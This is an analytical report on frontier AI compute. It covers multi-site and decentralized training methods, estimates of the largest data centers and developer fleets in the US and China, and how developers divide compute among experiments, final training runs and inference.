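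Developers are now building clusters that span longer distances, largely because power is hard to get in one location. SemiAnalysis suggested that Google could link its campuses in Ohio with those in Iowa and Nebraska to train a single model on several gigawatts. Microsoft is connecting its AI data centers, including the Fairwater sites, so that several regions can share a training run. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data* (Shilov, 2026) reports that by November 2026, Google, Cisco and Marvell were all working on networks to join clusters in different regions.

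Epoch AI estimated 5 × 10^28 FLOP for a 10-gigawatt training run. It based the estimate on an example in which 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 km of fiber, train a model for 100 days. The model has 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active.

1. The model reads 2,000 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimates the critical batch size at 1.1 billion tokens, so the run has about 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each.
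2. To lose no more than 5 percent of the time, the sites must exchange gradients in under 250 milliseconds.
3. Signals need 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network. Links of 6 million gigabits per second can send the gradients in the remaining time, for a total of about 220 milliseconds.
4. The fiber and switches cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

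The result depends heavily on the batch size. The formula in *Power Lines* gives a batch of 360 million tokens instead of 1.1 billion, so each step would last only about 1.5 seconds. The same exchange would then add 14 percent to the training time, unless the chips could do other work during the exchange. That would be a significant delay, but the run would still be possible.

The links would also have to be much faster than existing ones. Microsoft advertised up to 400,000 gigabits per second for its network in 2025, a fifteenth of the speed in Epoch AI's example. A single link with all of that capacity could, in the same time, exchange gradients for a model of nearly 5 trillion parameters, which is in the size range of current frontier models.

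Epoch AI still expects developers to prefer large single sites where they can get enough power. Long links add points of failure, and fiber that crosses several states needs many permits. A future training method might also need more communication between chips, which would favor keeping them in one place. For a company that can pay for dedicated fiber, using one site is more convenient but not technically necessary.

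### Training over slower links

Someone with chips in many small data centers is unlikely to have dedicated fiber between them. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, training a model like DeepSeek-V3 with ordinary data parallelism would take 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Training over such links requires a method that sends far less data.

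The best-known way to train a model across several sites is DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others, then sends them the total change in its weights. The sites combine these changes into a shared update. With 500 steps between exchanges, communication falls 500-fold with only a small loss in quality. Later versions send the update in pieces while training continues, and use 4 bits or fewer for each number.

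DiLoCo needs more computation as the number of sites grows. Epoch AI reads the follow-up research as showing that eight sites need about 1.5 times as much computation as one to get the same result, and extrapolates to six times as much for 10,000 sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) interprets the same research more optimistically, emphasizing that the method works better as models get larger and sometimes outperforms ordinary data parallelism. Both interpretations can be true, because a larger model may offset some of the loss from adding sites.

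A newer version of DiLoCo lets sites continue without waiting for one another. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, trained models with up to 9 billion parameters on eight separate groups of chips and matched the benchmark scores of ordinary training with about a hundredth of the bandwidth. They also mixed two types of TPU, one 18 percent slower than the other. When every group had to wait for the slowest, the chips did useful work 84 percent of the time. Letting the groups proceed independently raised that to 100 percent, with similar scores. A buyer who has collected several kinds of chip would also have faster chips waiting for slower ones.

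Experiments over slow links have reached larger models but are still far from the frontier. Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) showed in *DiLoCoX* that they could pretrain a model with 107 billion parameters over links of one gigabit per second. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes the largest collaborative run over the internet. Participants, who could join and leave freely, trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens, compressing their updates more than 146-fold. By the rule of 6, the run took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4 and an eightieth of Llama 3.1 405B's total.

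Some of that gap is due to a lack of chips. In December 2025, the largest active network that Epoch AI found ran about as fast as 2,300 H100s at 40 percent utilization. Epoch AI estimated that training over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, and would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued. It doubted that volunteers and small companies could assemble enough chips to catch up this decade, but thought much larger runs were technically feasible.

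Others are more doubtful about the technology. Erdil, quoted in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, considers the internet too slow and unreliable for frontier training. According to the article, joining several small data centers is more promising. It is not yet clear how good the links must be. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated DiLoCo over long-distance fiber and found that a network needed 5 bits per number and could miss 2 percent of the exchanges. But that network had only 22,000 parameters, and the tests on language models covered only early training or brief fine-tuning.

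### Why reinforcement learning splits more easily

Reinforcement learning needs much less communication between chips than pretraining. Most of the chips generate attempts at tasks, and each group of chips that holds a copy of the model can do this independently. Each group occasionally receives new weights and sends back text and scores, which are tiny compared with gradients. The attempts can come from a version of the model two to five updates old, so the chips can keep generating while new weights arrive.

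Prime Intellect, a company that develops decentralized training, used this approach for INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. Over 800 nodes contributed to the training, which Epoch AI calls the largest decentralized run of its kind. The machines that generated attempts used four times as much computation as those that updated the weights. The company trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, in one place, although it was a larger project. The method has been shown to work for models of moderate size, but a frontier model would need several servers at each location just to hold a copy.

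As developers shift computation from pretraining to reinforcement learning, the share of a training run that must happen in one cluster falls. Epoch AI expects that much of the computing power in a real 10-gigawatt project would go to generating training data and attempts at tasks, and it treats pure pretraining as the worst case for splitting a run across sites.

### Scattered purchase and scattered use

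A company that buys chips in many small lots can still use them all at one site. If it made 125 purchases of ten eight-chip servers each, it would have 10,000 H100s, which it could put in one building with about 13 megawatts of power for the servers. In 100 days at 40 percent utilization, those chips could complete a training run of 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly as large as Llama 3.1 405B's.

Gathering the chips in one place has practical requirements. They should come as whole servers, because tensor parallelism relies on the fast links inside each server. The buyer also needs switches, optical cables, spare parts and engineers who can find faults. Finding faults can be hard even for Meta, which traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers, with some investigations lasting several days. A buyer of diverted chips may have to do this without the manufacturer's help. If the chips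 arrive over many months, the early ones have to wait for the rest, although the owner can use them for smaller jobs in the meantime.

Who owns the chips matters more than the size of each lot. If 125 unrelated companies each bought ten servers for their own use, no one would have a cluster of 10,000 chips. A developer could rent the servers, but would have to train across many sites or persuade the owners to move them. The total number of diverted chips therefore measures how much computing power has moved, but not how large a training run any one developer could carry out.

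If the 10,000 chips stayed at eight sites, DiLoCo's estimated penalty factor of 1.5 would reduce the same 100 days of work to the equivalent of 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, still slightly more than GPT-4's total. This would be risky because the run would use about 70 times as much computation as Covenant-72B. It would be safer to gather enough chips for pretraining and use the rest for reinforcement learning. At INTELLECT-2's ratio, a reinforcement-learning run on 10,000 chips would need only about 2,000 of them in one cluster. The other 8,000 could be at any site with enough servers to hold a copy of the model.

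## How the frontier developers compare

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI each use at least one site far larger than anything a buyer of 10,000 scattered chips could assemble. Their largest sites range from about 640,000 to 1.5 million H100e, and each could repeat the largest known training run in under a month. SpaceXAI has the largest site, but at the end of 2025 it probably had the smallest total fleet of chips among the five.

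### The largest site of each developer

The figures below come from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a database of 99 sites, as of late November 2026, except those for Google's site, which come from Epoch AI's *Google Pryor (North)* (2026). IT power is the power capacity of the computing equipment, excluding cooling. The last column shows how long the whole site would take to perform the estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train Grok 4, with 16-bit numbers and 40 percent utilization.

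| Developer | Largest site | Chip owner | H100e | IT power (MW) | Days to repeat Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 | 10 |
| OpenAI | Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 | 14 |
| Anthropic | New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 | 18 |
| Meta | Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 770,000 | 676 | 19 |
| Google DeepMind | Pryor, Oklahoma (probable) | Google | 637,000 | 368 | 23 |

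Google comes last partly because it spreads its chips over many medium-sized sites. Epoch AI's profiles of *Google Council Bluffs (East)*, *Google Columbus* and *Google New Albany* (all 2026) put the sites at 339,000, 332,000 and 324,000 H100e. The last two are in the same metropolitan area and together have slightly more computing capacity than Pryor. Epoch AI counts buildings as one site if they share an owner or operator and are less than about 10 km apart, whether or not a network connects them. It considers DeepMind's use of all four Google sites speculative.

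Pryor's figure is the least reliable in the table. For it to be right, the newer of the site's two buildings would have to provide about 1,900 H100e per megawatt, while the older one provides about 490. Epoch AI lists only TPU v5 chips at the site, which could hardly explain such a difference. Either the new building holds a later chip or the estimate is too high. The July 2026 edition of Epoch AI's *Google Pryor (North)* had projected 763,000 H100e from the same amount of power.

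### How the record grew

The company then called xAI began converting a former Electrolux building in Memphis into Colossus 1 in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). Colossus 1 became the largest site less than five months later, and which site is largest has changed several times since.

| Date | Largest site | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
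| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | 388,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 471,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 686,000 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 |

The table is consistent with Epoch AI's finding of a doubling every seven months, but that rate is uncertain because so few sites have held the record. When Epoch AI randomly varied the sizes and dates within their likely errors, estimated growth ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year.

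Meta's Prometheus is not in the table because Epoch AI has lowered its estimates of the cluster's size. The June analysis had Prometheus setting the record twice, at 490,000 H100e in February 2026 and 760,000 in May. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* (2026) now gives 419,000 for both months, which is less than New Carlisle had at the time. Fairwater Atlanta may have briefly regained the record. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026) estimates that it expanded to 769,000 H100e on June 14, one day before Colossus 2's estimated expansion to 1.1 million. Either date could be months off, so it is unclear which expanded first.

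Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, after which several much bigger ones are due. It projects that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin will grow from 446,000 H100e to 4.5 million by the second quarter of 2028 (*Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*, 2026), and that Meta's Hyperion site will have 5.2 million in late 2029 (*Meta Hyperion*, 2026).

### Why the site with the most power had less computing power

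Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists New Carlisle as still the largest site by power on November 6, 2026, with 1,037 megawatts to Colossus 2's 946. But Colossus 2 already had over a third more computing power, because its chips provide more computing power per watt. New Carlisle runs on Amazon's Trainium2, which provides 0.66 H100e and uses about 871 watts, including its share of the servers and networking. A GB200 provides 2.53 H100e and uses about 2,090 watts. A megawatt therefore supports roughly 750 H100e of Trainium2s or 1,210 H100e of GB200s.

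By late November, Colossus 2 had expanded to 1,246 megawatts and led in both power and computing capacity. With chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, New Carlisle's 1,037 megawatts would support about 1.2 million H100e instead of 818,000.

Newer chips also explain why the record for power capacity has doubled only every ten months, by Epoch AI's count, while the record for computing power has doubled every seven. These sites typically use 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance.

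### How outsiders estimate the size of a site

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a building's cooling equipment indicates how much power its chips can draw. Epoch AI identifies the chillers and cooling towers in satellite images and estimates the IT power they could support. It then estimates how many chips that power could run, assuming the owner has bought the kind it usually buys. It checks these estimates against construction permits and air-quality permits for gas turbines. If the owner has disclosed the number and type of chips, Epoch AI starts from those instead, which is more reliable.

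Both methods work for Colossus 2. SpaceX's S-1, a filing required before it could sell shares to the public, describes the site's first cluster as about 110,000 GB200s using 210 megawatts. At 2.53 H100e per chip, that is 278,000 H100e. Adding 14 percent to the 210 megawatts for networking and other equipment gives 239 megawatts of IT power. The filing also describes a second cluster of 110,000 GB300s and an expansion of at least 220,000 more. Together, the 440,000 chips come to 1.11 million H100e.

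Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that this equipment needed 946 megawatts in June. The cooling equipment in the images could support about 850 megawatts and the power supply about 900. The two methods agree to within about 10 percent, although the images alone could not show which chips were inside.

New Carlisle is harder to assess from overhead images because Amazon cools it with outside air and needs no large cooling plant. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) relies mostly on construction progress, using the rule of thumb that a building starts operating five months after its roof is complete. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in an October 2025 interview that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana, which roughly matched the estimate for the first seven buildings.

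A finished building may still be idle, so the analysts look for signs of activity:

- At Prometheus, an infrared drone video from August 31 showed warm roof vents on four of six tents that Meta uses as data halls. The gas plant beside them was running at 69 percent of its capacity, which fits four tents out of six.
- At Pryor, a drone recorded spinning fans on the cooling towers on September 8, as Epoch AI reports.
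- At Alibaba's site in Zhangbei, snow had collected in some of the chillers' fan openings in December 2025. Warm air from a working chiller would have melted it.

### How wrong the estimates may be

For sites that have held the record, Epoch AI expects its estimate of computing power to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value 80 percent of the time, and its dates to be within three months. For other sites, the margins are a factor of 1.5 and six months.

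Some revisions have been larger. On April 17, 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) put Abilene's operating capacity at 0.6 gigawatts. Five days later, a post by Oracle implied that only about half was running, and Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records the correction. The estimate for Alibaba's Zhangbei site fell from about 130,000 H100e in June to 32,000 in July. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) assumes the site uses Nvidia's weakened H20, and a wrong guess about the chip can change the result several-fold even if the power estimate is right.

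Company statements can be less accurate than satellite estimates. In January 2026, Musk announced that Colossus 2 was the world's first gigawatt training cluster. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite images showed only 350 megawatts of cooling. Epoch AI now estimates that the site had 239 megawatts of IT power in January and did not approach a gigawatt until June.

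Colossus 2's first place is fairly certain, because SpaceX has disclosed most of the chips. The order of the next three sites is much less certain. Abilene's figure is only 1.3 times that of Prometheus, and both figures include buildings that Epoch AI assumed were finished by November. In September, Oracle confirmed that it had delivered six of Abilene's eight buildings, which Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) puts at 764,000 H100e. The last firm evidence for Prometheus, from the drone video, supports 536,000 H100e.

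The database may also omit a large site entirely. In September 2026 it covered an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power, and its coverage was best in the United States.

### Whole fleets

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each developer had for research, training and inference at the end of 2025. The last column gives each developer's largest training run with a public estimate.

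| Developer | Fleet, December 2025 (H100e) | 90 percent range | Largest run with an estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 2.15 × 10^25 (GPT-4) |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 5 × 10^25 (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 3 × 10^26 (Fable 5.0, a guess) |
| Meta | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 5 × 10^25 |
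| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) |

The five fleets add up to 6.1 million H100e, a little under a third of what chip designers had sold by then. The ranges for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that either could have had the largest fleet. Anthropic's fleet was almost certainly smaller than OpenAI's, and SpaceXAI's was probably the smallest.

SpaceXAI's chips were far more concentrated than the other developers'. At the end of 2025, its two Colossus sites held about 554,000 H100e, or 90 percent of its total. Anthropic had about 40 percent of its computing capacity at New Carlisle, and OpenAI had only 15 percent at Abilene. Comparing developers by their largest sites therefore overstates SpaceXAI's capacity relative to OpenAI's.

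The column for training runs reflects what developers have disclosed more than how strong they are. The Google and Meta figures come from *Power & grid demand*, a web page that reproduces Epoch AI's estimates. Google's model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, dates from 2023. The figure for Anthropic is Nesov's guess. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, when it had a small fraction of its present fleet, and its later runs have probably been much larger. The only good estimate of a recent large run is for SpaceXAI's Grok 4. Completing that run in 100 days would have taken nearly three-quarters of Colossus 1 as it stood in early 2025.

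### How analysts estimate a fleet

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has disclosed its total electrical power over several years. It had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that each year's additional power went to the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time, after a short delay for installation. Electrical power grew about 9.5-fold in two years, but computing power grew 17-fold, from 103,000 to 1.74 million H100e, because the newer chips do more computation per watt.

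OpenAI's spending provides an independent check on the estimate from power. OpenAI reportedly paid $16.3 billion for cloud computing in 2025. At the rental prices of the time, that implies 1.64 million H100e at the end of 2025, close to the estimate from power. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, with 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from power.

Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts most likely refers to IT power alone. If it also includes cooling and other overhead, OpenAI's fleet was only a little over a million H100e, and DeepMind and Anthropic may both have had more.

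The estimate for Anthropic has a weaker basis. It starts from an OpenAI memo to investors, which is not a neutral source on a rival. The memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Anthropic's reported spending on cloud computing in 2025 was only 42 percent of OpenAI's, which suggests a smaller fleet. But Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, and it uses many Trainiums and TPUs, which are cheaper than Nvidia's chips. Its Amazon sites alone probably provided 500,000 to 700,000 H100e, so a total of around a million is plausible.

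The main difficulty with Google and Meta is deciding which of the parent company's chips to count. Google uses accelerators for its other products and rents many to outside customers, and nobody outside the company knows exactly how many are left for DeepMind. The estimate for SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because the company owns its chips and has disclosed how many it has.

Counting rules also affect the comparison. Cloud companies sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which they run on the cloud companies' own chips. Epoch AI includes this computing power in Anthropic's fleet, because Anthropic pays for it, but tries to exclude it from OpenAI's. Including or excluding it could change either estimate by 10 to 25 percent.

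### Growth during 2026

No comparable estimates exist for late 2026, but the new sites give a rough idea. OpenAI gained 764,000 H100e at Abilene, which would bring its fleet to about 2.5 million. It probably also uses part of the 827,000 that Microsoft added at its two Fairwater sites. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple the previous year's figure.

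Anthropic gained 347,000 H100e at New Carlisle and took over all 276,000 at Colossus 1. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) lists another 234,000 for October at a site called Lake Mariner. These additions bring Anthropic to about 2 million H100e, not counting its share of Colossus 2. Both totals assume the companies kept all their older chips and leave out any smaller sites.

*Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) reported in September that the expansion would give SpaceXAI nearly 1.44 million GPUs in operation. If the new chips are GB300s, their servers alone would need about 1.3 gigawatts, more than all of Colossus 2 has now. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach 1.5 gigawatts in early 2027, which leaves room for only a fraction of the new chips. The full 660,000 are therefore unlikely to be running by the end of the year.

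### Owners and users

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all the computing power at Colossus 1, which has over 220,000 GPUs. Anthropic thus gained in one month about as much computing power as it had in total at the end of 2024. Its competitor SpaceXAI still owns the chips, so a comparison based on ownership would count all of that computing power as SpaceXAI's.

Such a change can also make older data misleading. Epoch AI's chart of record-holding sites lists each site's current user for every date, so it shows Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 even in 2024. A reader could wrongly conclude that Anthropic had the world's largest site in September 2024.

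SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2, its largest site, with Anthropic and Cursor, which makes a coding tool. If the 325,000 GPUs in Anthropic's agreement are all GB200s and GB300s at Colossus 2, Anthropic has about 820,000 H100e there, more than half the site. If the number includes the 220,000 GPUs at Colossus 1, Anthropic has only about 270,000 H100e at Colossus 2. SpaceXAI's own share could therefore be from about 650,000 to 1.2 million H100e, minus whatever Cursor uses. At the low end, SpaceXAI would have less computing power at its largest site than OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta has at theirs.

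OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. At Abilene, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. At Fairwater Atlanta, the data-center company QTS constructed the buildings, Microsoft owns the chips, and OpenAI probably shares them with Microsoft. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* confirms that the linked Fairwater sites support OpenAI, Microsoft's AI researchers and its Copilot products, but does not give each one's share of the computing capacity.

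When judging who could carry out a large training run, it matters more who uses the chips than who owns them. Ownership matters for export controls because the rules apply to chip sales and shipments.

### Chinese sites

The largest known site in China has about a fifth of the computing power of Pryor, the smallest of the five American sites in the first table.

| Site | H100e | IT power (MW) | H100e per MW |
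|---|---|---|---|
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | 123,000 | 221 | 560 |
| Huawei Wuhu | 97,000 | 199 | 490 |
| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 | 170 | 480 |
| Envision Galaxy Ulanqab | 48,000 | 118 | 410 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | 32,000 | 169 | 190 |
| Colossus 2, for comparison | 1,475,000 | 1,246 | 1,180 |

Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) suggests that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, may use the largest site, which runs on Huawei's Ascend 910C. Horinger, in the same region of Inner Mongolia, uses the 910C and the older 910B. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) relies partly on coloured streaks in satellite images, left by moving cooling-fan blades, to judge which buildings are running.

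Horinger and Zhangbei have almost the same electrical power, but Horinger has two and a half times as much computing power. The difference comes from Zhangbei's H20s, which do little arithmetic for the electricity they use. But counting in H100e understates Zhangbei's usefulness for inference. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that an H20 may serve users better than an H100.

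Chip counts can also overstate a cluster's computing power. Quartz (2026) reported that Alibaba and China Telecom had opened a data center in Guangdong with 10,000 of Alibaba's Zhenwu chips. ChinaTalk's figures imply that Alibaba's chips average 0.15 H100e each, which would make the data center equivalent to about 1,500 H100s.

At the Ascend 910C's rated speed, the largest Chinese site could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about four months, and Horinger could do so in about six. Both would take longer in practice because the chip delivers less than its rated speed. A run that large would also leave the developer little capacity at the site for anything else.

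The same number of chips also makes a bigger difference at these sites. Ten thousand H100s would add less than 1 percent to Colossus 2 but about 12 percent to Horinger.

Epoch AI does not expect the gap to close soon. It projects 388,000 H100e for the VNET site in late 2027 and 4.5 million for Fairwater Wisconsin a few months later. The American site would then be about 12 times as large, the same ratio as between Colossus 2 and the VNET site today.

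### China's total, including chips abroad

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have access to about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, or about a seventh of the world's total. They rent about 1.03 million of these abroad, and Chinese-made chips provide about 904,000. Legal imports add 460,000, and smuggled chips make up roughly a sixth of the Chinese total.

A separate ChinaTalk analysis reached almost the same total by a different method, estimating how much computing power Chinese models need for training and use. According to ChinaTalk, the two authors compared notes only after finishing. The agreement is encouraging, but both methods have such wide margins of error that it could be partly luck.

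Rented capacity is the least certain part, at 600,000 to 1.8 million H100e. ChinaTalk added up known projects by ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and others, mostly in Southeast Asia, and allowed for unreported capacity. The biggest unknown is a cluster that ByteDance uses with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia. Epoch AI put one of the very large sites in Johor, DayOne Nusajaya, at 280,000 H100e in January 2026, more than twice the largest known site in China, but did not identify its user.

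ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use this capacity for large training runs, because of the delay in sending signals over such distances. A reader's comment on the article disputes this and is more convincing, because a developer in Beijing can run a whole job inside one Malaysian cluster. The chips exchange their results locally, and only instructions, data and the finished model have to cross the border. The reader suggests that China's restrictions on exporting user data are a more serious obstacle.

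Excluding rented chips, the estimate for China itself is about 1.8 million H100e. Another comment cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, which is close to ChinaTalk's figure, but only 800,000 if it refers to 8-bit arithmetic.

All the AI chips in China, 1.8 million H100e, would together roughly match OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, but they are divided among many competing companies. The five Chinese sites in the table account for about a fifth of them. The rest must be in smaller installations or in large ones that outside analysts have not identified.

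## What the chips are used for, and how that shapes demand

In 2024, OpenAI, the frontier developer with the most detailed spending figures, spent less than a tenth of its compute budget on the training runs that produced released models. It spent the rest on experiments and inference. Forecasts of chip demand nonetheless often start from the size of the next training run. Large runs do influence what developers order, because each needs a great many matching chips in one place at the same time.

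### Final runs, experiments and inference

A final run is the training run that produces a released model. Experiments are all other research computing: small trials of new methods, jobs that generate training data, and training runs for models the developer never releases. Companies usually report both together as research and development (R&D) and list inference separately.

Epoch AI estimates from press reports about documents shown to investors that OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024. Final training runs cost roughly $500 million, about a tenth of the R&D spending and 7 percent of the total. GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of that $500 million. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, and the middle of those ranges gives about $400 million.

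The R&D total is uncertain, partly because the documents date from September 2024 and so include a projection for the last quarter. They also spread the cost of research compute over several years. Epoch AI guessed that the period was two years and so doubled the reported $1 billion to $2 billion. Without that adjustment, R&D would total $4 billion, and final runs would account for about 12 percent of it.

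Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, checked whether OpenAI was unusual. MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers, disclosed their R&D spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final training runs accounted for 22.6 percent of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on the training cost of one video model, which could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without its video models, MiniMax's share is 12.2 percent.

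The table combines these results with Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending. The row for OpenAI in 2025 divides the company's $16.3 billion cloud bill roughly evenly between R&D and inference, a split Epoch AI infers from reported figures. For the Chinese developers, the final-run shares and the spending figures cover slightly different periods.

| Developer | Period | R&D compute | Final runs' share of R&D | Inference compute | Inference share of total |
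|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5.0 billion | 10% | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | about $8 billion | unknown | about $8 billion | about 50% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | unknown | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | $142 million | 23% | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai | January–June 2025 | $183 million | 12% | $9 million | 5% |

OpenAI's spending on compute rose by $9.5 billion in 2025, and about two-thirds of the increase went to inference. This excludes the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models in its own products. Epoch AI's high estimate is that those chips equal a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. Counting them would raise inference from 50 to 60 percent of the total.

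If experiments count as training, then training accounted for nearly three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and half in 2025, so it was still a major source of demand for chips. But most experiments are much smaller than a final run, and a developer can spread them over many clusters, so they don't create demand for one enormous cluster.

These are shares of spending, and shares of FLOP would be somewhat different. Denain and Wu point out that chips used for experiments spend more time idle, between jobs or while researchers fix errors. Final runs therefore account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending. Spending is the better measure of chip demand because developers pay for chips even when they are idle.

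### Why research takes so many chips

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for how researchers and chips combine to improve AI software:

progress ∝ labor^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Labor here includes work done by AI. If AI agents quadruple the amount of research labor while compute stays the same, progress rises only 2.1-fold, because there isn't enough compute to test all the new ideas. The value of an additional chip also rises 2.1-fold, so the developer has good reason to buy more. Quadrupling both labor and compute quadruples progress. The exponents are assumptions, but Tadepalli's argument depends only on labor and compute each becoming more useful when there is more of the other.

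Anthropic already uses many agents this way. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of the company's disclosures, reports that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026. About 30,000 agents were active at once on one internal platform. Running those agents is technically inference, though it serves research. It doesn't need one large cluster, because separate groups of chips can run separate agents.

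Anthropic published the disclosures in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company included compute allocation because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Safety research used 6 percent of AI R&D compute in the week of July 13–20.

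Sources disagree about what a second figure, 12 percent, measures. PyTorchKR presents it as safety's share of the R&D compute used in AI-led work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* gives it as the share of all R&D compute that went to AI-led work. PyTorchKR's version fits better with a measure meant to track safety research. On either reading, the numbers divide research compute by purpose and don't show how much went to final runs. They also cover only one week, and a week during a large pretraining run could differ greatly from the next.

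Research and customers compete for the same chips. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, has said that the company reserves a minimum amount of compute for developing models even when that makes it harder to serve customers, according to Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*. Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO* reports that a surge in use of Claude in 2026 made the service less reliable at busy times. If a company reserves compute for research and underestimates customer demand, it has to limit customers' use or rent more chips.

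AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario in which AI takes over much of AI research, predicts a larger role for research, with the leading developer in 2027 spending 35 percent of its compute on experiments, 20 percent on generating training data, and 20 percent each on training runs and serving outside users. OpenAI has so far moved the other way, as inference rose from about a quarter to half of its compute spending in one year.

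### One large run as a share of a fleet

A run of 10^27 FLOP, about twice the estimate for the largest known run, would occupy 292,000 H100s for 100 days, or 29.2 million chip-days. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.743 million H100s at the end of 2025. The run's share of a year's capacity would be:

29.2 million ÷ (1.743 million × 365) = 4.6 percent

Epoch AI's uncertainty about the fleet puts the share between 3.7 and 6.4 percent. For SpaceXAI's smaller fleet, it would be 13 percent.

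The run would also be a small part of OpenAI's compute spending. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost $1.4 billion, about 3 percent of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. Epoch AI reported in May that rental prices had risen about 30 percent that year, which would bring the cost to $1.8 billion. OpenAI could do several such runs a year and still use most of its chips for other work.

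### Why large clusters still shape orders

A training run uses a larger share of a company's chips while it lasts than the annual average suggests. The 10^27 FLOP run would occupy 17 percent of OpenAI's chips for its 100 days. GPT-4.5 may have taken a much larger share, although its training run accounted for only about 6 percent of the year's compute spending. If OpenAI's fleet grew steadily between the year-end estimates, it probably had about 200,000 H100e in mid-2024. A cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s would have been a fifth to a half of that.

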